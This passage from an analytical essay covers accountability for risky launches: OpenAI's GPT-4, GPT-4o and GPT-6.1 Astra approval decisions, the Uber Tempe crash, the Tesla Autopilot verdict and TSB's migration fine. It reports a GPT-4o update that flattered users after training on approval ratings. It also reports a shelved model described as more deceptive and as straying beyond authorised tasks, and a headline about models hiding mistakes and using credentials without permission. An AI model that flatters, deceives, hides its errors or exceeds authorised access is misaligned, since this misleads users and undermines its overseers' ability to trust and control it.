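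OpenAI's other public reply is about Altman's brief removal as chief executive in November 2023. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had spent years "withholding information, misrepresenting things that were happening at the company" (Fortune, 2024). Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, said the company was disappointed that Toner kept returning to the matter. He added that an independent review had found that the old board did not act out of "concerns regarding product safety or security" (Silicon UK).

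Taylor and Toner could both be right. Directors may remove a chief executive because they no longer believe what they are told, including about safety approvals, even if they don't think any product is dangerous. Another former director, Natasha McCauley, gave roughly that reason in testimony reported by Piedmont Exedra. But neither Taylor's reply nor the point about Musk's motives shows whether the joint board approved one enhancement or three. The joint board's decision would settle that question. Hagey's insiders describe what Toner learned, and Microsoft's paper confirms that GPT-4 was reviewed but doesn't list the features the review cleared.

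The allegation in the dispute over the three enhancements is that the directors received a false account of what the reviewers had decided. Nobody alleges that reviewers missed a danger or that a manager read their warning and launched anyway. Of the three failures, a false account is the easiest to prevent, since the joint board could have sent its dated decision straight to the directors. David Schizer, a governance expert paid by Musk's side, testified that if Molo's facts were true, a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His reasoning holds regardless of Musk's motives, because directors who are misinformed about a review have no reason to step in.

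### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Two years later the reviewers' doubts did reach the decision-makers, who launched anyway. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

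OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch, gives the fullest account of the decision and describes several kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like the model |
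| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | OpenAI reports no warning; no launch test tracked sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model feels to use | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off; none flagged sycophancy by name |

OpenAI then had to weigh good metrics against a few testers' unease, and it launched the model. "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," the company wrote. It did not say who made the decision, and its account uses "we" throughout for those who trained the model, those who tested it and those who approved the launch.

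The title says OpenAI missed the problem, which is only partly right. Reviewers neither measured sycophancy nor named it, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. But some reviewers did report that something was wrong, and whoever approved the launch gave more weight to users' ratings. If a manager had asked those reviewers to spend another two days finding out what bothered them, they might have identified it as sycophancy.

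The decision to launch is easier to defend than it looks in hindsight. Testers who try every update will often find one that feels odd, and a company that let any such remark stop a launch would rarely launch anything. The main flaw was in the A/B result, which supported the launch much less than it seemed to. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training, then used the same sort of rating to judge the result. Because people tend to like agreeable answers, a model trained partly to win approval was likely to do well in a test of approval.

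OpenAI also thinks the sycophancy may have come from a combination of several changes, each of which looked beneficial when tested alone. The retailer's refund limit and approval tool failed in the same way, and signing off on each change separately would not have caught the problem.

Staff watched the early reactions for two days and by Sunday could see that the model was not working as intended. They changed its system prompt late that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. So OpenAI could withdraw a product quickly once the people in charge agreed that it was faulty.

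OpenAI then changed its approval rules. Before April 2025, it had used its tests for deception and hallucination (stating false things as fact) mainly to track progress. Under the new rules, deception, hallucination and problems with reliability or personality would be grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence came from proxy measurements or testers' impressions, and even if A/B test results looked good. OpenAI promised to explicitly approve each model's behaviour, add tests for sycophancy and publish known limitations with each update. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release.

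These rules cover what may block a launch, but the account doesn't include who can block it or how strong an impression must be to outweigh good numbers. The same manager could read the same remark under the new rules and still go ahead, though it would now be harder to claim that such remarks aren't grounds for stopping a launch.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved before release

In September 2026 a review did stop a release. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped its plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

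Under the practice it described in 2025, OpenAI might have recorded a poor result on deception in a chart of progress without changing the launch date. This time, it dropped a flagship product a few weeks before launch because of such a result, which is good evidence that its alignment review can now stop a release.

It is weaker evidence about the 2025 rule on testers' impressions, because the test results were bad, so nobody had to weigh testers' vague unease against good scores. OpenAI was also dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in, and California had opened an investigation that month. A company in that position has strong reasons to hold back a model that strays outside its authorised tasks, and might be less strict without that pressure.

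Jain, the safety chief, explained the decision in public but may not have made it. Jain may have had the power to refuse the release, or may have made a recommendation that Altman accepted. The difference would matter the next time the two disagreed. Shelving the release also does not settle whether staff may keep using the model inside the company, where the July incident began.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6.1 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026). A sign-off record for the new model would be useful if it showed which tests GPT-6.1 Astra had failed, what OpenAI changed, and how much deception remained when someone approved the new model.

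### Who can approve a launch and who can refuse

OpenAI first set out its approval chain in December 2023, in the Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Anna Tong of Reuters and a Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore described the original version, and the outline has stayed much the same:

1. Staff test the model and report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel inside the company.
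2. The group studies the results and sends a recommendation to the executives and the board.
3. Altman and the leadership team decide whether to release the model.
4. The board can reverse their decision. Its Safety and Security Committee oversees the process.

The Safety Advisory Group has no veto. If it recommends against a launch, the leadership may launch anyway, and the group must then rely on the directors to read the recommendation and act on it. Under the framework's April 2025 version, the chief executive, Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk, so on paper OpenAI has a risk owner for launches.

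A single owner is a reasonable choice, but it leaves the board as the only check on a chief executive who wants to launch, and the GPT-4 dispute was about whether the board was getting accurate information from that chief executive. Sending the group's recommendations to the directors as well as the executives partly fixes this, but only if the directors have time to read them and enough expertise to challenge them.

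*OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reported the creation of the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Altman was initially among its leaders, which was awkward because the committee was to oversee his decisions. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, later became its chair.

The committee's position was strengthened on 27 October 2025, when OpenAI signed an agreement with California's attorney general in order to restructure. The agreement left the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation in control of the new for-profit company. It requires the Foundation to give the committee adequate staff and resources, and it gives the committee authority to halt a release. It also required the Foundation to appoint, within a year, one more director who does not sit on the company's board. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an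 AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026.

Critics of the restructuring think this is too little. They point out on their website, *OpenAI Report Card*, that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, all but Kolter and Christiano, also sit on the company's board, where investors expect them to care about returns. A coalition called Not For Private Gain has doubted since November 2025 that a handful of part-time directors can do the committee's work. These critics are campaigners and grade OpenAI harshly, but the doubt is fair. A committee with the power to halt a release still needs people who can work through the test results in the days before a launch, and "properly" staffed is a vague standard for a regulator to enforce.

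The lower steps of OpenAI's approval chain changed in the summer of 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, was leaving. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, wrote that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the role. One person who runs both can settle disputes between them quickly, but also has to answer for both slow research and unsafe models, and those duties conflict when time is short.

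Accounts also differ on whether the Preparedness team still exists. Under the 2023 framework, this team wrote the reports that the advisory group reads. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). If the newspaper is right, the advisory group now gets its evidence from someone else, and outsiders do not know who.

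OpenAI publishes a good deal of the evidence, including system cards, the public reports on safety testing that accompany its big launches. In September 2026 it added a formal process for investigating and disclosing worrying behaviour by its models, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (2026). System cards show how a model scored, but they are not written to include the advisory group's recommendation, the name of whoever accepted the residual risk, or any reasons for departing from the advice. Without that information, an outsider cannot judge the approval or distinguish a launch that every reviewer supported from one that the leadership pushed through.

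### Florida's case against Altman

Florida's attorney general is trying to hold Altman personally liable. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June in Highlands County, names Altman and five OpenAI companies as defendants. The state alleges that they deceived the public about ChatGPT's safety and that the product has encouraged suicides, helped mass shooters and made children dependent on it. The state is suing for public nuisance and under Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices.

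Chief executives are not ordinarily liable for everything their companies do, so Florida has to connect Altman with the conduct. It alleges that he took part in "creating, directing, delivering, or approving" that conduct, set safety policies and has "personally chosen which ChatGPT features are greenlit and put into production". The state needs these allegations early in the case because Altman lives in California, and Florida cites his alleged personal involvement as the reason its court has jurisdiction over him.

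The Preparedness Framework helps the state somewhat, because a company that leaves launch decisions to its chief executive cannot easily argue that he had nothing to do with them. But his authority to approve a feature does not show that he approved it knowing what the reviewers had found. The state pleads most of its facts on "information and belief", and it relies on a New Yorker article based on interviews with more than a hundred people for its account of Altman's character. Dated approvals that carry Altman's name, with the warnings attached, would be stronger evidence.

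A signed approval makes a company easier to hold to account, but it is also the best evidence against the person who signed it. An executive facing a suit like Florida's might therefore prefer group decisions that nobody signs. "We decided to launch," OpenAI's phrase about GPT-4o, is safer for each individual than a signature. That incentive would be weaker if courts treated a missing record as a failing in itself. A careful record can also protect the signer by showing that the decision was reasonable given the evidence available at the time.

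Florida wants damages and an end to the practices it describes. A separate criminal investigation began after state prosecutors read ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. If the civil claim against Altman succeeds, executives at other AI companies will want to know what they are approving. If the court dismisses Altman but lets the rest of the case proceed, the company, rather than the person who accepts its residual risk, will pay for any harm.

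### Whether reviewers can safely object

Every step of the chain depends on what the testers and researchers at the bottom are willing to report, and in the autumn of 2026 several of them left on bad terms. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches, resigned and explained why in the Atlantic on 3 October. He argued that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that Robinson attributes the problem to culture rather than a missing rule, and wants AI laboratories to copy the layered backups that keep nuclear plants and busy airports safe when somebody makes a mistake. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

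Robinson's essay came out five days after the news that OpenAI had cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. The cancellation is awkward for Robinson's argument because it showed that OpenAI could stop a launch. But Robinson, who worked on twelve launches, objects that reviewers have too little time before each decision. One cancellation does not refute that, since even a hurried reviewer will notice if a model fails its tests plainly enough.

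Around the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the July incident. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, and Balesni tested models for misalignment. They sent a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, among others, and published it on 8 October.

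CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reported that OpenAI responded the next morning, saying a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company has a serious interest in protecting such information, because it holds unreleased models and designs that rivals and hostile governments would want, and its security depends on staff not deciding for themselves what to share. OpenAI has not said that it dismissed anyone for criticising a launch.

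In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking a story about new model designs to the press and say they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. They write that the July investigation had no precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". By their account, Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access, but the department failed to do so. They say Wang then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

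OpenAI says the policies were clear, and the researchers say the company was still writing them. Dated copies of the policies would be strong evidence of who is right, but OpenAI has not released its evidence. In the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) and two other advocates for whistleblowers note that Altman called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators "a great idea" on 12 September, less than three weeks before the dismissals. They also write that Balesni was told OpenAI had lost trust in him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. That is one side's account of a private conversation, but if it is accurate, the company was encouraging outside scrutiny while punishing an employee for taking part in it.

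The dismissals may make OpenAI's reviews worse even if they were fully justified. The GPT-4o testers could report only a feeling that the model was slightly off, and people keep such remarks to themselves when they are unsure what might get them fired. The three researchers say that former colleagues are already afraid to speak, though outsiders cannot check this. They asked OpenAI to bring in outside auditors, as it had promised, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI could grant the second request without conceding anything about the dismissals, and its remaining reviewers would then know what they may say and to whom.

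## The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Arizona prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. They later charged Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the driver's seat, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Nobody attacked the car and it never left its permitted route, so this case concerns only safety checks.

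OpenAI's testers had an advisory group to report to, but Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had over a thousand employees and no safety department. The fullest account of its decisions is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB looks for causes and does not assign blame, and US law forbids the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

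### What the software detected

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. It was travelling at 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, about 350 feet ahead.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
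| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between the same two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; collision imminent |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time its classification of her changed, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it repeatedly treated a person walking steadily across the road as a new object. Uber had also not designed the software to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk. The company knew that people did this, since it used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for jaywalkers. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

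At 1.2 seconds before impact, preventing the collision would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. The software then delayed emergency braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay, called action suppression, to give the software time to recheck the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the operator got no alert when it began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could avoid the crash altogether. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow the car gently. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

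### How Uber came to rely on one person

Volvo sells the XC90 with its own emergency braking, which detects pedestrians and cyclists, but Uber's design switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies gave technical reasons: the two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking switched on, varying how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo's simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the company had an interest in a good result. But when Thatcham Research in Britain ran a similar test with a real car and a dummy, the car either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

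The one-second delay is easier to defend. Experimental software raises false alarms, and a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. Another vehicle hit a test car from behind in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents that Uber had recorded in autonomous mode since September 2016. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay could be reasonable on technical grounds. It objected that Uber had combined the delay with a rule against braking hard when braking could only soften an impact, and had also removed other protections.

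One of those protections was a second person in the car. Until the autumn of 2017, one operator watched the road while another logged unusual events on a laptop. Uber then moved the logging to a tablet, gave the job to the driver and removed the second operator. It told investigators that this was an operational decision, which allowed it to increase the number of test vehicles. The driver now had more to do and no colleague in the car to object to phone use.

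Each car had a camera facing the driver, but managers rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found through these few checks that 18 operators had broken the ban on phones. It dismissed nine and retrained nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

The NTSB attributes all of these decisions to the division as a whole. It names no engineer or manager in its account of them and mentions no document in which anyone accepted the risk. The nearest thing to a risk owner was the head of operations, who also had to act as safety manager despite having no experience in safety management. That person was supposed to judge the dangers of a test programme they were also responsible for running.

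Uber had no formal safety plan and nobody whose sole job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads, so it had little that could be called a safety review. The NTSB does not describe managers overruling a reviewer. The division's trainers knew about jaywalkers, its engineers knew when the car would not brake, and its supervisors knew that operators used their phones, but nobody had the job of putting these facts together. Some people may also have kept quiet. Ryan and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Macrae, who found that staff were under pressure to deliver because they feared for the division's survival, and that they had little power or encouragement to raise safety concerns.

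Uber restored most of the missing protection within nine months. By the time it resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's braking could stay on, removed the one-second delay, put a second operator back in each car and set up a separate safety department. But the test programme was much smaller, limited to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

### What Vasquez did

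The case against Vasquez is strong. Records from her phone and the streaming service show that a television programme was playing throughout the drive. While the car was moving, she spent about a third of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, including 23 glances in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been using the company's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data show that she had not.

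Street lights lit the road and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time. It therefore named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and the fact that Herzberg, who had methamphetamine in her blood, crossed outside a crosswalk.

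The NTSB also faulted Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. Research in fields from air traffic control to shipping shows that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring and get worse as the machine becomes more reliable. It is therefore doubtful that anyone could have done Vasquez's job perfectly, alone and at night, on a loop she had already completed 73 times. That difficulty does not excuse watching television, which is a choice rather than a lapse of attention.

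### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, its human operators can take the blame for something over which they had limited control, which protects the technology's reputation. The title compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her main examples are the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. News reports focused much more on the pilots' mistakes than on the frozen speed sensors and confusing alarms that led to those mistakes.

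Elish thinks only some accidents produce a moral crumple zone. One is more likely when an accident is highly publicised at once and somebody was visibly at the controls. By contrast, when a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame went to its manufacturer. The technicians had no way of knowing the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had already spent months tracing the fault by the time the public heard about the overdoses.

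Both conditions held in Tempe. Elish wrote before prosecutors charged Vasquez and before the NTSB's final report, but the city's police chief had already said that Uber would likely not be at fault and that he or she would not rule out charges against the driver. Television stations repeatedly showed footage of Vasquez looking down and then gasping, but the footage could not show how anyone had decided that she should be alone in the car.

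Still, Vasquez fits the idea less well than the Air France pilots do. They were trying to fly the aircraft despite misleading alarms, whereas she was neglecting a duty she understood. She could have put the phone away at any point, and if she had, Herzberg would probably have lived. It is hard to say that she was the wrong person to blame for this.

Elish is more persuasive about people other than Vasquez. Vasquez controlled where she looked, but not whether the car would brake or whether anyone checked the recordings. Blaming one person doesn't reduce the blame others deserve, so her guilt doesn't settle how much her managers deserve. They could hardly plead ignorance under Dennis Thompson's test, which is whether mistakes of that kind were probable. Occasional checks had already caught 18 operators with phones, so the managers had good reason to expect it to happen again.

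The technology's reputation also suffered, since the NTSB criticised it at length and Uber redesigned it. But the people who had chosen to depend on a single operator avoided blame. A civil trial might have required some of them to explain that choice, but Uber settled with Herzberg's family out of court. According to Ryan and colleagues, the company preferred to say it had "resolved" the case, because it did not admit liability.

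### A responsibility model of the crash

Ryan and colleagues use the crash to demonstrate a method for finding gaps in responsibility. They draw two diagrams. The first shows each party and its tasks, with arrows for who is responsible for what, who uses whose output and who is subordinate to whom. For the second, they mark each task that went wrong with a word from standard hazard analysis, such as "late" or "insufficient", then change the arrows to show what kind of responsibility resulted.

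| Party | Task before the crash | Finding afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator | Oversee testing, with voluntary safety assessments | Inadequate control |
| Uber's self-driving division | Maintain a safety culture, analyse risks, develop the software, train drivers and monitor their attention | Insufficient risk assessment and monitoring; answerable as an institution |
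| Driving software | Warn of a collision | Late warning; a cause only |
| Safety driver | Watch for collisions and intervene | Insufficient watching and late intervention; answerable, and criminally liable for endangerment |
| Other road users | Help to avoid collisions | Herzberg; a cause |

Tracing the diagram's arrows back from the late warning shows the gap. Inadequate risk assessment gave the engineers poor safety requirements for the software, which then warned the driver so late that she had almost no time to react. The software cannot be held responsible for its poor performance. Somebody at Uber could be, if careless safety engineering led to it, but the accident report names no individuals, so the diagram shows only the company. That leaves the driver as the only person in the diagram who can be held responsible for the collision.

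This gap comes from the method's sources, and Ryan and colleagues make it slightly worse by treating safety culture as a collective obligation of the division. That may be true morally, but it gives nobody in particular the task of noticing when the culture is bad.

Uber could have drawn the first diagram before its cars went on the road. Ryan and colleagues draw one for a medical tool that predicts complications of diabetes. They mark how each task might fail, then give extra tasks to whoever can best reduce the harm. An engineer at Uber could have written "missing" beside the driver's task of watching the road and looked for whatever would catch that failure, without having to predict that the software would misclassify a woman with a bicycle. In the summer of 2017, a second operator in the passenger seat might have warned the driver. After the change that autumn, there was only the software,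 which would not brake hard if a crash had become unavoidable.

The same exercise would have shown that no named person was assigned to monitor drivers' attention. But Ryan and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a real safety case, and they built their Tempe model with hindsight. A company in a hurry could also fill in "the operator will watch the road" without examining it further.

A sign-off record for the change to one operator would have been harder to overlook, provided it stated the residual risk that the car might hit a pedestrian without braking hard if the operator looked away. The record would not have stopped Vasquez from streaming a programme, but it would have identified someone who approved the tests knowing what depended on the operator's attention.

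### The Tesla verdict

A Miami jury has since divided responsibility between a distracted driver and a carmaker, which no court did in the Tempe case. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026). It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

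Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers", as quoted by Carscoops. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, responsible for the rest. The jurors concluded that Tesla's design and rollout of Autopilot had helped enable his inattention, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports an award of $42.6 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages.

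A civil jury can split fault by percentages, but a criminal court has to convict or acquit each defendant separately. Vasquez's conviction therefore does not mean that she was wholly to blame. If Herzberg's family had gone to trial, a jury reasoning like the one in Miami might have given Uber more than a third of the fault, because Uber had hired and trained Vasquez and had a camera pointed at her, while McGee was Tesla's customer.

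Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Several outside groups filed briefs supporting the company on 9 July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose web page *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, objects to any legal duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Alabama and Georgia joined him. Unlike Uthmeier's suit against OpenAI, the Tesla case has no executive as a defendant, so even if the verdict survives, it will not establish who at the company approved Autopilot's design.

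## TSB Bank's systems migration and the fine on its technology chief

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts. Five years later a regulator fined Carlos Abarca, who had been the bank's chief information officer. The system was ordinary banking software, not AI, but the case is useful for AI because TSB had recorded in advance who was responsible for the risk of the move. The regulator could therefore start from a list of names and duties, whereas investigators of the Tempe crash named no manager who had chosen to rely on a single operator.

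### The Senior Managers Regime

In 2013 a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped accountability for the financial crisis by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016. Two regulators run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) oversees the soundness of banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how they treat customers.

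The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes how the regime works. Nobody can take a senior management role without a regulator's approval. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities listing the duties they answer for, and the bank combines these statements into a map of who manages what. Banks must assign certain duties, including outsourcing, to a senior manager. This makes it hard to leave an important duty unassigned, though two managers can still divide one between them.

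Senior managers must also take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with the regulators' rules. A bad outcome is not enough for a penalty. To penalise Abarca, the PRA had to establish that TSB broke its rules on outsourcing, that he was responsible for TSB's compliance with them, and that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that compliance. It judged his conduct against "the range of reasonable responses" for a chief information officer in his position. It did not have to show bad intent, and it did not find that he had acted dishonestly or recklessly, or had broken the rules deliberately.

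The second of those points is usually the hardest to establish when many people have contributed to a failure, but at TSB it was easy to establish. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), Abarca was responsible for the bank's technology, for designing and managing the migration, and for the relationship with its main supplier. TSB's register of material risks also listed him as owner of the risk that the migration would cause "operational instability or a degradation in resilience and poor customer outcomes".

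TSB's technology chief had some of the authority a risk owner needs. He was instrumental in postponing the migration in 2017, and he chaired the committee that oversaw its delivery. But the board had final approval, so he did not fully control the decision to migrate, even though he owned the risk.

### The migration and its harm

TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and planned to move it to a British version of Sabadell's platform by the end of 2017. Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, built the platform with 85 subcontractors. Abarca had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company before he joined TSB, so he was supervising his former firm. The PRA did not criticise him for that, but it found that TSB as a whole had relied too heavily on SABIS because the two belonged to the same group.

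TSB later conceded that it had set the original migration date, November 2017, on "very little information". In September 2017 it decided to draw up a new plan. Nine days later it announced that it would migrate in the first quarter of 2018 instead, almost a month before its board approved the new plan. The plan contained 15 principles for limiting risk, but TSB departed from three of them as testing ran late. For example, it dropped a separate phase for repeating old tests after engineers had changed the code. In February 2018 Sabadell told investors in London that the migration would take place on 21 April. TSB maintained throughout that it would not migrate until it was ready, and the PRA accepted that TSB held this view.

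The bank switched over on the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking all failed to some degree. Customers who went to branches instead had to queue, and the computers there were also slow. All 550 branches had problems. Going back to Lloyds' system was practically impossible. The PRA put the number of affected customers at 1.9 million, and TSB did not return to normal until 10 December. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) records 225,492 complaints and £32.7 million in redress by the following April.

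One of the faults involved TSB's two data centres, which were meant to share the work, with a device directing each customer to one of them. Because of a configuration error, a customer could log in at one centre and have the next request go to the other, which had no record of the login. The customer then saw a message that the session had expired.

TSB had planned to test both data centres together under a heavy load, and its testing forum confirmed that plan on 28 February 2018. SABIS then proposed to test only one, because the full test would have taken live services such as cash machines offline for several hours. TSB accepted the proposal outside the forum and did not document the decision. The FCA thinks the full test would probably have found the problem.

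The technology staff regarded the change as purely technical and saw no risk in it, so the reviewers missed that danger, though they reported others. The Prudential Regulation Authority's (PRA's) *Final Notice* (2022) on the bank describes how TSB's own risk team warned that the compressed testing would probably let some material defects through, and the executives prepared to fix them after the launch. On 13 April the PRA told TSB that, if it went ahead, it should give "a clear articulation of the risks which have been accepted and why". A US federal official has to sign a similar statement before a government system goes live. The board discussed the PRA's concerns on 18 April and decided that TSB had dealt with them.

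### The supplier's letter and Abarca's assurance

Abarca had asked SABIS for assurance that the platform would perform as promised. The PRA's case centred on SABIS's reply and what he did with it.

| April 2018 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 | SABIS asks its critical subcontractors to confirm that they are ready |
| 5 | SABIS writes to Abarca that it expects to be ready by 19 April. Some tests are unfinished, and one of the four critical subcontractors has yet to reply |
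| 10 | The last subcontractor replies. TSB's board decides to give up its fallback, a separate copy of Lloyds' system |
| 17 | SABIS finishes the remaining tests. Abarca signs a statement for the board that SABIS is prepared |
| 18 | The board considers a 972-page memo recommending the migration and sets up a sub-committee to authorise it |

SABIS, the supplier, was predicting the results of its own work when it wrote that it felt "comfortable that we will not find any cause for concern" in the tests still to come. The subcontractors had produced most of their confirmations within about a day of being asked, and all but one came with tasks or tests still to finish.

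Each senior executive had to sign a statement that their part of the bank was ready. The statements were identical except that Abarca's had an extra paragraph about SABIS. He wrote that SABIS was prepared and had confirmed to him that it "will have performed its obligations" by the time of the move. He added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." He did not attach SABIS's letter, and nobody put it in the board's papers, although it was in an electronic store of evidence. The directors therefore read a firm assurance from their own executive without seeing how tentative the supplier had been.

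The PRA expected Abarca to have asked more questions before he signed. He could have asked SABIS for a new letter after the last tests and found out whether it had examined its subcontractors' confirmations or merely collected them. He also had reasons to doubt SABIS's capacity. Services that had already moved to the new platform, including the mobile app and cash machines, had suffered faults, and some repairs had been slow. In October 2017 TSB's chief risk officer had told the board that the bank still could not understand its exposure to SABIS and the firms it relied on. TSB never formally reassessed SABIS in response to the faults or the report.

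The PRA found that Abarca had not done enough to check SABIS's work, although his staff spoke to SABIS throughout, the subcontractors were established firms under contracts that met the rules, and outside consultants had written more than 40 reports on the programme. It held that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities", and that a contract requiring good work does not replace checking whether the work is good. Abarca could rely on SABIS's assurance only after testing it, even though SABIS belonged to the same group as TSB.

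The PRA concluded that the technology chief's failings contributed significantly to the disruption. His breach was failing to ask questions, although the PRA did not trace any particular fault to a question he had not asked, and a second letter from SABIS might have been as confident as the first. The PRA did not penalise him for the decision to test only one data centre, although that decision came from the technology function he ran. TSB had a signed statement about the supplier but no document about the test, and the signed statement led to the personal fine.

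### What Abarca and the bank paid

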